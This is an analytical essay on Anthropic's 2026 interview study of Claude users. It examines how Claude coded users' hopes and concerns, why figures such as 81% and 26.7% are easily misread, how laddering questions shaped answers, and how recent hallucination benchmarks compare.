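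These rates don't transfer directly to the interviews, which had different categories. The sentiment classifier also measured emotional tone, while the interview classifier measured people's opinion of AI. But the tweets suggest that disagreement between Claude and people is most likely in the middle of the scale, and the 67% depends on where Claude draws the line between a 4 and a 5. High overall agreement can also hide poor agreement in one category. In the trial's transcripts, Van Nuenen and colleagues found that their model and human coders agreed well overall but poorly on one of five themes.

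Small error rates matter most for rare concerns. In a hypothetical case, if 3% of respondents raised a concern, and the classifier correctly labeled 90% of them but also gave the label to 4% of everyone else, it would report 6.6%. That is more than double the true share, even though about 96% of the classifier's decisions were correct. Several of the published concerns have shares below 7%.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns of a related problem for outside researchers who use Anthropic Insights, the tool for studying conversations in bulk. When Claude has to make a judgement about every conversation, it will make one even if nothing in the conversation supports it. Anthropic therefore recommends including an option such as "nothing notable". The interview study did allow for people without concerns, who made up about 11%, and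 for people without a vision, but its seven categories for what AI had delivered show no such option.

The same advice also supports Anthropic's choice to base the interview study's percentages on fixed categories. Researchers should use fixed categories to measure how common something is, because letting software group similar answers gives different groups each time.

In the 2025 study, people moved between topics so freely that the human raters struggled to agree on a single topic for each conversation, so Anthropic allowed several. For the visions in the interviews, it allowed only one label.

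### Coding one interview by hand

The developer who published *anthropic research subject #80,508* found none of their answers quoted in Anthropic's findings, and the labels Claude gave the interview are unknown. The labels below are one reasonable reading of the transcript, based on the published definitions.

| What Claude had to label | Best fit | Others that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Vision (one) | Professional excellence | Life management; creative expression |
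| Step already taken (one) | Cognitive partnership | Technical accessibility; productivity; research synthesis |
| Concerns (any number) | Autonomy and agency; meaning and creativity; jobs and economy; wellbeing and dependency | Sycophancy; cognitive atrophy |
| Occupation | Software engineer | None |
| Sentiment (1 to 7) | 5 | 4 |

The developer's vision is the hardest part to classify. The developer wanted help with "researching, organizing, planning, exploring and thinking", to clear the small tasks that piled up on side projects. Anthropic defines professional excellence as AI taking over routine tasks so that a person can concentrate on higher-value work. That fits, except that a side project is not quite a profession. Life management covers organisational support and relief from mental burden, which fits the planning and the pile of small tasks. The developer's image of conducting a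 symphony is close to creative expression, which Anthropic describes as overcoming barriers between imagination and execution.

Professional excellence seems the best choice because the developer wanted the small tasks gone in order to do better work, though someone who gave more weight to the first answer could defend life management. Whichever label Claude chose, the other wish isn't counted. The 13.5% for life management is the share of people for whom Claude judged it the main wish, so the share who wanted it at all must be higher. Allowing several visions per person could also change the ranking, because personal transformation is ahead of life management by only 0.2 percentage points, or about 160 people.

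Merging categories would not solve the problem. Anthropic summarizes the nine visions in broader groups, but life management belongs to "making room for life" and professional excellence to "doing better work", so the developer's interview could still fall into either group.

The programmer in *what the ai* also fits two categories, creative expression and learning and growth. They wanted an AI partner for 3D modelling, both to make more games and to learn the craft. According to Anthropic, many people began by talking about productivity and named a different aim once the interviewer asked what greater productivity would make possible. An office worker in Colombia praised AI for making them more efficient, then mentioned cooking with their mother instead of finishing tasks. Claude's label for such a person depends on whether it uses the first wish or the reason behind it, and on whether the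 interviewer's follow-up brought out that reason.

The developer objected to products that override a user's instructions, feared that careful thought would stop mattering, and did not want autonomous systems to replace large parts of the economy. Multiple labels make these concerns easier to code, but a coder still has to decide how much concern is enough for a label. The programmer, for example, brought up artists whose work AI companies use without paying, but did not think copying it was really a problem. A coder could count this as a concern about data rights or leave it out.

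### Why unreliability has two figures

Anthropic states in its report that 26.7% of respondents were concerned about unreliability and that 37% mentioned it as a harm, a difference of about 8,300 people. The lower figure comes from answers to one question, whether AI could develop in ways that go against the person's vision or values. For the higher figure, Claude looked anywhere in the interview for substantive discussion of unreliable AI getting in the way of good decisions. Someone who mentioned an invented citation while describing their work, and later named job losses as their fear, would count only towards the 37%.

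Searching the whole interview did not raise every figure this much, and for jobs the figure went down:

| Named as a concern | Share | Discussed as a harm anywhere in the interview | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | 26.7% | Unreliability | 37% |
| Jobs and economy | 22.3% | Economic displacement | 18% |
| Cognitive atrophy | 16.3% | Cognitive atrophy | 17% |
| Wellbeing and dependency | 11.2% | Emotional dependence | 12% |

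Claude searched different parts of the interview for the two measures, and the definitions also differ. "Jobs and economy" includes inequality and stagnant wages, while "economic displacement" is narrower. The burden of checking AI's work counts as unreliability in the list of concerns, but in the search of whole interviews it can count as a separate harm, "illusory productivity".

Unreliability probably rose the most because people ran into it in everyday use and mentioned it while talking about other things. People who had seen it firsthand accounted for 29 of the 37 percentage points. The 26.7% figure better measures how many people see unreliability as a threat to the future they want, while the 37% figure better measures how many had a complaint about it.

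Which part of an interview Claude searches can change what is recorded about a person. The developer mentioned the bad days with the chatbot only at the end, so a classifier could record them as firsthand experience of emotional harm if it searched the whole interview, but would miss them if it searched only the answer about concerns.

### Quotations, the Quote Wall and the electricity comparison

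Claude also picked out quotations it judged representative. Anthropic's staff checked these for identifying details, removed the names of other companies' AI products, and sometimes replaced a detail, such as the name of an illness, with a general description in square brackets. Many of these quotations are on the Quote Wall, a public web page where visitors can filter them by region, vision, concern and other attributes.

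The quotations show what a category contains, but they are a poor guide to how common an experience is. In the section of its report on what AI had already done for people, Anthropic prints two quotations about productivity, the main benefit for 32% of respondents, and five about emotional support, the main benefit for 6%. Anthropic acknowledges that emotional support was a small category and explains that these answers were among the most affecting.

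One American respondent complained that an assistant that sounds sure but is often wrong imposes a "fact-check tax". Anthropic prints this under misinformation, which it illustrates with deepfakes and propaganda, but the complaint fits unreliability better because that category explicitly includes the burden of checking. The respondent may have received both labels, but the example still makes the boundary between the two look blurred.

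Anthropic wrote that people without concerns tended to see AI as a neutral tool, "comparing it to electricity or the internet". The main report includes no quotation to support this summary and no count of how many respondents made the comparison.

Comparing AI to electricity implies that AI is useful, ordinary and here to stay, so it matters whether respondents made the comparison themselves. If many people with no concerns chose it independently, it is a finding about how they think. But it could also have come from the interviewer, which restated people's answers in its own words, from Claude, which sorted the transcripts, or from the researchers, who wrote the summary. Searching the respondents' own messages for the word "electricity" would settle the question.

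### What outsiders can check

Nobody outside Anthropic can run that search. Anthropic released the transcripts of its trial on professionals, but its terms for the December sessions allow only its own staff with a need to know to access users' answers. Li's work on the trial's transcripts is a good reason for caution. But the restriction also means that outsiders can't relabel the interviews, try other definitions or measure how often Claude was wrong. They can still check whether the published figures add up, compare quotations with definitions, and read the few transcripts that participants put online.

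Anthropic did give outside researchers access to some of its other data in 2026. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, which Anthropic published on 26 August, describes a pilot with research groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic believes this was the first time outside researchers had run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data.

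The three groups wrote questions for Claude to answer about each conversation and tested them on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Anthropic then ran the questions on about 250,000 conversations per group from April and May 2026. The conversations came from Claude.ai for Stanford and Oxford, and from Claude Code for METR. The researchers received counts and Claude's descriptions of groups of similar conversations, but never saw the conversations.

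Anthropic reviewed this material first and removed or redacted between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups of conversations in each study. It also dropped all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected the wording had led Claude to produce misleading descriptions. Anthropic could review the researchers' work for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and anything that would help people misuse Claude, but could not block findings it disliked. It published the same aggregate data the researchers had received.

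The pilot let outsiders ask their own questions about how people use Claude. It covered ordinary conversations, not the December interviews, so it didn't test the percentages for visions and concerns. With the same method, outside researchers could write their own definitions of life management or unreliability, and Anthropic could apply them to the 80,508 transcripts and return only the counts. That would show how much the results depend on Anthropic's categories without giving anyone else access to what respondents wrote. A person would still have to read some of the transcripts to find out how often Claude mislabels an interview.

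## March 2026 results: what users wanted and whether they had got it

Professional excellence was the most common vision, but it accounts for fewer than one in five respondents. Anthropic published these shares for the nine visions:

| Vision | Share | What the person wanted AI to do |
|---|---|---|
| Professional excellence | 18.8% | Take over routine tasks, so that they could concentrate on complex problems, strategy and mastering their profession |
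| Personal transformation | 13.7% | Act as a guide, coach or companion for personal growth, health or emotional wellbeing |
| Life management | 13.5% | Organise schedules and tasks and reduce their mental burden |
| Time freedom | 11.1% | Free up time from work and chores for family, friends, hobbies, travel or rest |
| Financial independence | 9.7% | Bring economic security, for example through investments, passive income or a business |
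| Societal transformation | 9.4% | Help solve problems such as disease, poverty, climate change and inequality |
| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% | Help start and grow a business, giving one person the capacity of a team |
| Learning and growth | 8.4% | Teach them skills and subjects, or satisfy their curiosity |
| Creative expression | 5.6% | Help make art, games, music, films or books |

About 1% of respondents did not describe a vision.

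### What professional excellence covers

The people in this category wanted to do their jobs better, not to spend less time on them. One healthcare worker in the United States received 100 to 150 text messages a day from doctors and nurses, and documentation took up much of the worker's mental effort. Once AI relieved the pressure of documentation, the worker had more patience with the nurses and more time to explain things to family members. If the worker had gone home earlier instead, "time freedom" would have been a better label.

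Anthropic was not surprised that this vision came first, since people use AI heavily for work. It describes the vision as nearly universal across regions, whereas life management was especially popular in North America and entrepreneurship in Africa. The main report does not break the visions down by occupation, so readers can't tell whether programmers, for example, wanted this more often than nurses.

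### Why the ranking depends on the categories

Professional excellence was the most common vision, at 18.8%, but the ranking can change when researchers group the same answers differently. If Anthropic had split professional excellence evenly into getting rid of routine tasks and mastering one's profession, each half would have had 9.4%, behind four other visions. If it had instead merged life management with time freedom, since both involve relief from chores, the merged category would have come first with 24.6%.

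Anthropic also sorts the visions into broader groups. It puts roughly a third of them under making room for life, through more time, money or mental bandwidth. Another quarter are about doing better work, and about a fifth are about becoming a better person. The rest are about making something or fixing the world. These proportions match the table if the groups are made up as follows:

| Group | Visions | Total |
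|---|---|---|
| Making room for life | Life management, time freedom, financial independence | 34.3% |
| Doing better work | Professional excellence, entrepreneurship | 27.5% |
| Becoming a better person | Personal transformation, learning and growth | 22.1% |
| Fixing the world | Societal transformation | 9.4% |
| Making something | Creative expression | 5.6% |

Work now comes second only because Anthropic counts financial independence as making room for life. That grouping fits an entrepreneur in Honduras who imagined relaxing while AI did the work and built the wealth. But Anthropic's definition of financial independence also includes building a business, which is close to entrepreneurship. If the whole category of about 7,800 people moved to the work group, work would lead with 37.2% and making room for life would fall to 24.6%.

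The Next Web reported that the most common answer was closer to "give me my life back" than to a wish for productivity. That fairly describes Anthropic's broad groups, but in the original nine categories the most common answer was doing better work, and the wish for free time came fourth.

Researchers who study why people buy things have run into the same problem. Kilwinger, then at Wageningen University, compared several ways of analysing interviews that trace a person's choice of product back to their values. Coding the answers at a basic level gave different results from condensing them into broader categories. Kilwinger also found that something a respondent does not mention can still be important to them. This is another reason to expect that each share understates how many people wanted that thing.

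Different categories can produce an entirely different list. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) sorted people's wishes by the values they expressed, and one person could express several. Truthfulness came first, at 49%, and nobody asked for wealth. Truthfulness describes how an AI should behave, while Anthropic's visions describe what a person would get from it. An Anthropic respondent who mainly wanted AI to tell the truth would have been hard to place among the nine visions, and would more likely have been counted among the people worried about unreliability.

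### From productivity to family and free time

Anthropic reports that many people first talked about productivity but gave other priorities when the interviewer asked what their wish would make possible. A wish to automate emails, for example, became a wish to spend more time with family. A freelancer in Japan wanted to use less brain power on clients' problems and have time to read more books. Anthropic concluded that these people really wanted a better life outside work. It thinks most of the visions people described were fundamentally about wanting AI to help people live better, "not simply work faster".

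Market researchers call this kind of questioning *laddering*. An interviewer starts with a choice someone has made and keeps asking why it matters until the person arrives at a value or an emotion. In one interview about snacks, a participant preferred flavoured chips because of their strong taste. The taste made them eat less, which kept them from getting fat and gave them a better figure, and that mattered for their self-esteem. If the researcher had stopped at the first answer, they would have recorded taste as the reason instead of self-esteem.

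Both answers are true, but the researcher decides how many times to ask "why". If an interviewer asks often enough, almost anyone will explain a wish for AI as a wish to live better, because people seldom want things they expect to make their lives worse. Anthropic's conclusion about most of the visions is therefore hard to prove wrong. Its more specific observation that people who talked about productivity often went on to talk about family and free time is more informative, because they could have talked about something else.

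The follow-up questions might have brought out an aim people already had, or led them to come up with one on the spot. The wording gives some reason to suspect the second. The interviewer asked the visual effects artist in *Interview with Claude* what an AI assistant would make possible "beyond just better planning", and what "the larger hope" behind it was. It asked the programmer in *what the ai* what help with 3D modelling would "open up in your life", and the developer in *anthropic research subject #80,508* what AI would "free you up to actually do". All three questions presented the first wish as a means to something bigger, so someone who just wanted better planning would have had to reject that premise to say so.

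People can usually find an answer to such questions. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), researchers had a chatbot powered by GPT-4 interview people about what an AI like ChatGPT should consider when it responds to a contentious question. Each interview was meant to produce a "values card", a description of what the person pays attention to when making a choice. About 97% of participants ended up with one, including people who had started with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder". The researchers took this as evidence that people can express their values if they are asked the right questions. But a method that draws a value from nearly everyone would also draw one from people who had never thought about the matter.

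According to *Dolphins, Volcanoes, and Insights* (2025), an article on laddering in the qualitative research magazine QRCA Views, most respondents have not thought deeply about the reasons for their choices before an interviewer asks. The first answer could therefore be a habit of speech and the later one more considered, but the later one could equally be something the respondent thought of only seconds earlier.

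The published transcripts suggest that the questions did not force people towards family and leisure. The developer talked about craft, the programmer wanted to work on indie games more often, and the artist wanted to stop worrying about forgetting things. None of them gave family or rest as their answer, though three transcripts can't show how often others did.

The interviewer's summaries are harder to defend than its questions. *AInterviewer* (2026), which describes another system for AI-led interviews, says follow-up questions should help people develop their own answers. The interviewer did this when it asked the developer what they would do with the time, but not when it restated the artist's wish as a wish for better work, because there it supplied the answer itself.

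Some respondents described what they had done with their time, which is better evidence than a statement about what they would do, because people can easily misjudge how they would use an extra hour. The office worker in Colombia had cooked with their mother one Tuesday because AI had made them more efficient. A software engineer in Japan left work on time and collected their daughter from daycare on the day that AI first seemed to surpass human quality in a business task. But these accounts don't establish that family was the reason either of them had turned to AI.

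*What do you want from AI?* overstates its case when it says 80,000 people asked for their lives back "unprompted", because the interviewer had asked about the hope behind their wish. A commenter on the essay made a better case that the aims were real. They had run large studies inside other products and found that open questions drew intensely personal answers even without an AI to follow up. If that is also true of Claude users, some of them would have brought up their families without follow-up questions.

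The follow-up questions probably led many people to mention an aim beyond work that they did hold, but the evidence does not support treating it as their only real aim. A person can want both to write better reports and to be home by six. Many respondents still described work goals after the follow-up, since professional excellence and entrepreneurship together account for 27.5% of the visions, compared with 11.1% for time freedom.

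The main report does not include the number of people who changed their answer. Anthropic could count them by labelling each person's wish before and after the follow-up question. In a future study, it could also ask half the respondents a follow-up question about work, such as how the wish would change what they produce. If far fewer people in that half than in the other mentioned their families, the wording of the question would explain much of the shift.

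### Personal and societal transformation

Personal transformation is the most mixed of the nine categories. Anthropic found that 24% of the people in it wanted cognitive partnership and collaboration, 21% support with mental health, 8% support with physical health, and 5% a romantic connection with AI. The main report does not itemise the remaining 42%. One respondent in Hungary said that AI had modelled emotional intelligence for them, and that they could use the same behaviour with people.

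Only about 3.3% of all respondents mainly wanted a cognitive partner for personal growth, 2.9% mental health support, 1.1% help with physical health and 0.7% romance. The cognitive partner group is the least obvious fit for personal transformation, because someone who wants to think problems through with AI may be after better work or more knowledge. If Anthropic had put this group in another category, personal transformation would have dropped from 13.7% to 10.4%, and from second place to fourth.

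In *Anthropic Just Surveyed ~81,000 People About AI*, FLARE Collective (2026) put the number of respondents who wanted romance at about 550. The group studies AI companionship and sympathises with people who have AI companions. It argued that this is probably an underestimate, because these respondents volunteered the wish in answer to a general question, and many others with an AI partner would not have mentioned it first. The point is sound because each respondent has only one vision, and someone with an AI partner might still want help with their job most.

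But FLARE Collective also combined personal transformation, life management and the 6% who had received emotional support, and concluded that a significant portion of users have a personal, ongoing relationship with AI. The categories don't support that conclusion. The 6% comes from a different question, so it may include many of the same people. Life management is mostly about organisation. Many people in this category have trouble with executive function, the mental skills used to plan, remember and follow through on tasks, and wanted AI to do some of this for them. Wanting a calendar and grocery orders from AI, as the visual effects artist did, doesn't imply wanting its company.

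People who hoped for societal transformation wanted AI to benefit others, often for personal reasons. Health was the most common theme, according to Anthropic. People hoped that AI would detect cancer earlier, speed up drug development or make care available to more people. Many had lost relatives, lived with chronic illness, or seen a loved one diagnosed wrongly or late. A software engineer in Poland hoped that AI would help find a cure for their daughter's neural disorder.

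Education came next. Respondents in low- and middle-income countries hoped that a good education would no longer depend on wealth, and cited the shortage of teachers and the price of private tutors. Others wanted AI to free people from drudgery, repair broken institutions or deal with global crises. Anthropic did not publish the share of respondents for any of these themes.

The 9.4% figure for societal transformation probably understates how many users hope AI will improve the world. In the transcripts, the interviewer asked what people would choose if AI could help them "with anything in your life", which invites a personal wish. Someone who wanted both a cure for cancer and help managing email could reasonably have mentioned only the email. More people would have named societal transformation if they had been asked what AI should do for the world.

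### What AI had already done for people

The 81% of respondents who reported a step towards their vision are spread over six of the seven categories that Anthropic used for these answers:

| Result | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 32.0% | AI sped up work or automated repetitive tasks |
| AI hasn't delivered | 18.9% | AI fell short, could not yet do what the person wanted, or the person was not using it for that |
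| Cognitive partnership | 17.2% | AI helped the person develop ideas or work through problems |
| Learning | 9.9% | AI helped the person learn a skill or subject |
| Technical accessibility | 8.7% | The person built something that had been out of reach |
| Research synthesis | 7.2% | AI helped the person make sense of research or large amounts of information |
| Emotional support | 6.1% | AI offered comfort, personal guidance or company |

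Most productivity stories were about technical work, particularly developers finishing much more by themselves than they could before. One software engineer in the United States cut a 173-day process to three days. The technical accessibility stories came from people who could not have done the work at all without AI. A tradesperson in the United States had always wanted to program, but a learning disorder kept them from writing code correctly. They can now program because AI can interpret what they write despite the mistakes.

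An office worker in Ukraine who is mute built a text-to-speech program with Claude and uses it to talk with friends almost in real time. Someone in Chile who had owned a butcher's shop for more than 20 years, and had used a computer only two or three times, started a new business with AI. They started it for the money, but said they were now motivated by seeing the product help people.

*What do you want from AI?* suggests that AI's most important effect may be letting in people who were shut out, rather than speeding up those already doing the work. The counts don't settle this. Productivity was more than three times as common as technical accessibility, but writing a first program can change a person's life more than finishing a report faster. Some stories of access also fall under other categories. One, counted as learning, came from a lawyer in India who had developed a phobia of maths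 at school and had feared Shakespeare. With AI's help, the lawyer went back to trigonometry and read 15 pages of *Hamlet*.

People who described cognitive partnership, learning or emotional support often valued AI for being patient, always available and nonjudgmental. A student in India, whose professor taught 60 people and would not take many questions, could ask AI "dumb" questions at 2am. In Ukraine, many people used AI for emotional support during the war. These three categories add up to 33.2%, slightly more than productivity, so AI's patience and availability may matter to users about as much as its speed.

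Anthropic chose these quotations, but *what the ai*, a programmer's post, independently gives a similar reason for using AI. People who could help with a bug were usually busy, while a chatbot would answer at any time.

### Why 81% is not a fulfilment rate

A reported step can be very small compared with what someone would ask of a magic wand. For example, a person who wants AI to end poverty could truthfully report a step after getting help with one grant application. The Next Web nevertheless described the 81% as "a remarkably high fulfilment rate" and took it as a sign that the gap between what people want from AI and what they get is narrower than public debate implies.

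The published interviews contain examples of how loosely the step and the vision could be connected:

- The developer wanted to direct projects while AI did the small tasks, and had used Claude Code to research and build a feature in just that way. This was a close match.
- The artist wanted an assistant that would act without being asked and remind them of things. Their example was the forgotten render, but they had remembered it without any help and had to ask Claude Code to start it.
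- The programmer wanted a partner for 3D modelling. Their example was a software project in which AI kept them going when they lost motivation, and it involved no 3D modelling.

All three people reported a success, and a success in any of the six categories would have put them in the 81%. Those categories describe the kind of help a person received, not whether it matched what they wanted. None covers earning more money, having more free time or curing a disease, though many respondents wanted those things. The main report also doesn't give results separately for each vision, so it can't show whether people who wanted financial independence were any closer to it.

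The interviewer lowered the bar further by asking in a way that assumed a success. Someone with nothing relevant to report could easily describe the most closely related good experience instead, as the programmer seems to have done.

Selection bias matters just as much, because people who get nothing from a product tend to stop using it. Suppose 100 people try AI and it helps 50 of them towards what they want. If 45 of those 50 keep using it, but only 10 of the other 50 do, then 45 of the 55 remaining users, or 82%, can report that AI has helped them. A survey of those users would find almost the same figure as Anthropic did, even though AI helped only half of the people who tried it.

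The 18.9% for whom AI had not delivered is a large share, given that these roughly 15,200 people used Claude, cared enough about AI to spend time on an interview, and were answering a question that assumed success. But it is not a failure rate, because the category combines disappointment with wishes that no chatbot could grant and uses that people had not tried. One respondent in Germany complained that AI should be cleaning the windows and emptying the dishwasher, leaving them free to paint and write poetry. To measure fulfilment, Anthropic would have to ask both current and former users how much of their wish AI had met.

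## March 2026 results: what users worried about

Respondents' worries were more varied than their hopes. Anthropic traces most of the hopes to a few basic desires, for more time, more autonomy and more personal connection. The worries ranged from fake citations to human extinction. These were the thirteen main concerns:

| Concern | Share | What the person worried about |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | 26.7% | AI makes things up or gets them wrong, and checking its work cancels out the benefit |
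| Jobs and economy | 22.3% | AI puts people out of work, holds down wages or widens inequality |
| Autonomy and agency | 21.9% | AI makes decisions without oversight, people become passive, or others force them to use AI |
| Cognitive atrophy | 16.3% | People lose skills and stop thinking critically, and students skip the learning |
| Governance | 14.7% | Laws and democratic oversight are too weak, and nobody is clearly liable when AI causes harm |
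| Misinformation | 13.6% | Deepfakes and propaganda wear away people's shared sense of what is real |
| Surveillance and privacy | 13.1% | Governments or companies use AI to track people and exploit their data |
| Malicious use | 13.0% | Bad actors use AI for scams, hacking or weapons, including biological ones |
| Meaning and creativity | 11.7% | AI devalues human expression or takes away people's purpose |
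| Overrestriction | 11.7% | Safety measures are excessive or patronising, or block legitimate uses |
| Wellbeing and dependency | 11.2% | People become lonely, use AI compulsively or prefer it to human company |
| Sycophancy | 10.8% | AI is too agreeable and encourages delusions instead of pushing back |
| Existential risk | 6.7% | AI escapes human control or wipes out humanity |

Smaller numbers raised bias and discrimination (5%), copyright and data rights (4%), environmental costs (4%), harm to children and other vulnerable people (3%), damage to democracy (3%) and geopolitics (2%). Respondents voiced an average of 2.3 concerns. About 11% voiced none, some because they were confident that people would solve any problems by adapting.

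Some respondents worried about society and others about their own lives. An unemployed American compared people to the horses that cars replaced on city streets. A respondent in South Korea felt guilty about getting excellent grades by memorising AI's answers. Someone in Colombia who used to be known as an excellent writer in Spanish asked why anyone would now spend time on writing.

### What "top concern" means

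In the study, 26.7% of respondents mentioned unreliability as a concern, and Anthropic notes that for many of them it came up alongside other concerns and was not their main worry. Several reports on the study misread this figure. The company SmarterX wrote that 26.7% of respondents "cited hallucinations and unreliability as their top concern". IEEE ComSoc's *Anthropic Claude Users Reveal AI Hallucinations as their Top Concern*, a post on an engineering society's blog, gives a rounded figure for people who were "asked what worries them most", but the interviewer did not ask that question.

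More users mentioned unreliability than any other concern. That makes it defensible to call unreliability the biggest concern, as Kirchner and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Unreliability Top Concern Among Users, Reveals Anthropic Study* do. IEEE ComSoc is mistaken to conclude from this, in its opening sentence, that users care more about errors than about losing their jobs.

The published shares don't show which worry was most often people's greatest. Judging by those shares, respondents with any concern raised about 2.4 on average. If each of a person's concerns were equally likely to be the greatest, unreliability would come first for only about 11% of respondents. But if jobs were the greatest worry for half of the people who raised them, and unreliability for only a third of those who raised it, jobs would lead by 11% to 9%. Anthropic would have had to ask people to rank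 their concerns to find out.

The order in the table is also uncertain where the percentages are close. According to IEEE ComSoc, the economist Ilan Strauss, who directs the AI Disclosures Project, praised the study but pointed out that Anthropic had reported no confidence intervals. The sample is large enough that this matters little for most of the gaps, but jobs and autonomy are only 0.4 percentage points apart, and chance alone could produce a gap of about that size in a random sample of 80,508.

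The choice of categories affects the ranking more. A student in Japan felt that Claude was deciding where to draw the line in their use of it, and that even what they had just told the interviewer was not their own opinion. Anthropic prints this response under autonomy, but it would also fit under cognitive atrophy. If Anthropic had merged the two categories, the combined one would have ranked above unreliability, provided that at least about three in ten of the people worried about atrophy had not also raised autonomy.

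### Why worry about jobs predicted attitudes best

Anthropic found that concern about jobs and the economy predicted a person's overall view of AI better than any other concern did. People who raised it tended to view AI more negatively.

A less common worry can predict attitudes better if it divides people more sharply. Imagine 1,000 respondents, about 670 of whom are positive about AI:

| Concern | People who raise it | Positive among them | Positive among everyone else |
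|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | 267 | 64% | 68% |
| Jobs and economy | 223 | 55% | 70% |

In this invented example, more people raise unreliability than jobs, but enthusiasts complain about unreliability almost as often as sceptics do. Positive views are 15 percentage points less common among people who worry about jobs, compared with four points among those who worry about unreliability.

The real answers might plausibly follow this pattern. People who rely on AI every day run into its mistakes more often, but they can still like it and hope the next version will be better. People who fear for their jobs have less reason to welcome a better version, since a more capable AI could replace more of their work. In its April report on jobs, Anthropic found that this fear was more common in occupations where Claude already does more of the tasks.

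The link between worry about jobs and negative views of AI doesn't show that the worry causes the negativity. People who already dislike AI may list more harms, including job losses. Both variables also came from the same transcript. If someone spent half the interview on layoffs, Claude would probably have rated it as more negative for that reason, so the link is partly a result of how the variables were measured. Differences between countries may also contribute, because both worry about jobs and negative views were more common in wealthier regions.

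Anthropic went a little too far when it took the result to suggest that jobs are more salient than any other issue. A concern can strongly predict people's attitudes without being the one most of them think about most. Anthropic's main report also doesn't give the size of the effect, so readers can't tell whether concern about jobs predicted attitudes far better than the next concern or only slightly better.

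### Too restricted and too agreeable

About 9,400 people complained that AI is too restricted, and about 8,700 that it is too permissive or agreeable. One American feared an AI that becomes "too timid, too smoothed, too optimized for avoiding discomfort". Another said Claude had reinforced their mistaken view of problems in their family and should have been more critical.

Complaints about overrestriction and sycophancy are often about different behaviour. Overrestriction is mostly about what AI refuses to do, and sycophancy about what it agrees with, so the same chatbot could refuse to write a violent scene for a novel and then praise a hopeless business plan. The complaint about timidity fits both categories, because an AI that avoids discomfort will also avoid telling people they are wrong. Simply making AI more or less cautious would ease one complaint and worsen the other, but more candour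 and fewer needless refusals would satisfy many people in both groups.

One person can hold both views. The developer who published *anthropic research subject #80,508* had several bad days after a chatbot encouraged them to dwell on their insecurities. When the interviewer asked how to prevent this, the developer warned that safety systems could be "unnecessarily heavy handed" and that some harm would get past even very good detection. If the two concerns were unrelated, about 1,000 respondents would have raised both. Anthropic's main report does not include the actual number.

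In cases like the developer's, a chatbot that breaks off a conversation with someone who is upset may seem patronising, but one that keeps talking and agreeing may make things worse. Anthropic can't determine where to draw the line from the interviews, because they measure the number of complaints, not how often each kind of failure happens. Similar numbers of complaints also don't mean that Claude has the balance right, because a few harmful conversations could matter more than thousands of irritating refusals.

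More users may also worry about sycophancy than the 10.8% counted, because that share comes only from answers to the question about fears. The programmer in *what the ai* answered that question by talking about AI-generated art and raised sycophancy at the end of the interview.

### What the low figure for existential risk shows

About 5,400 respondents (6.7%) raised existential risk, the possibility that AI escapes human control or causes human extinction. One of them, an American software engineer, said that "nobody gets to grow up" if developers build superintelligence without making it safe first.

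The website AI Scroll called the low figure for existential risk surprising, given how much media attention the subject gets, and concluded that users are far more concerned about concrete, everyday problems. Researchers at University College London reached a similar view of AI researchers after asking more than 4,000 of them an open question. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers that the team's survey "suggests not". According to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), the question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3% named existential risk.

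The mistake in the headline about the 3% is the reverse of SmarterX's. The London team did ask researchers for their greatest worry, so its result is evidence of what they put first. But it can't show that only 3% worry about existential risk, because anyone who put it second couldn't say so.

Anthropic's question made people more likely to mention harms close to their own lives, because they tended to answer by naming threats to the wish they had just described. The follow-up questions reinforced this. In both *anthropic research subject #80,508* and *what the ai*, the interviewer asked why the thing the person had named felt "contrary to your vision". Someone who had wished for help with their calendar would more naturally mention an AI that gets appointments wrong than one that ends civilisation, even if they worried about both.

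Still, the question doesn't fully explain why existential risk came up less often than other dangers to society. The question also covered people's values, and many respondents looked beyond their own lives. In answers to the same question, governance came up more than twice as often as existential risk, and malicious use almost twice as often. This is reasonable evidence that existential risk came to these users' minds less readily than other dangers to society, but weak evidence about how likely or serious they think it is.

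The definition is also narrow, so the share of people worried about some kind of large-scale disaster is probably higher than 6.7%. AI that makes decisions without oversight counts under autonomy, and biological and autonomous weapons count under malicious use. One respondent in Britain warned that people could do more harm, and sleep better, once no human has to decide to harm someone. A marketer in Australia asked how anyone can responsibly develop something whose capabilities they don't yet understand. Anthropic printed that question under governance.

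Some people had thought about superintelligence and were not worried by it. When asked about fears, one developer brought it up only to argue that language models are unlikely to lead to it and that there is "a lot more human work between here and digital God".

### How unreliable AI is now

The interviews are about the AI models of 2025 and earlier, and models have changed a great deal since. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models from many companies, measures one part of unreliability, which is how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Its *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly. On the rest of those questions, the model admitted that it didn't know or gave only part of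 the answer.

When Artificial Analysis published the test in November 2025, a few weeks before the interviews, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Claude models had the three lowest hallucination rates. Claude 4.5 Haiku guessed on less than 30% of the questions it could not answer, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.1 Opus on 48%. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had rates more than three times Haiku's. Respondents were using some of the models least prone to guessing, but they still mentioned unreliability more than any other concern. Many of them, however, also had other companies' models in mind.

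Progress since then has been uneven. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut the rate from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without reducing accuracy. Artificial Analysis then removed questions that had become too easy, so later results are not directly comparable. On the new version, its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. Accuracy is a separate measure, since a model that answers more questions correctly can still guess often on the rest. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for the share of questions answered correctly.

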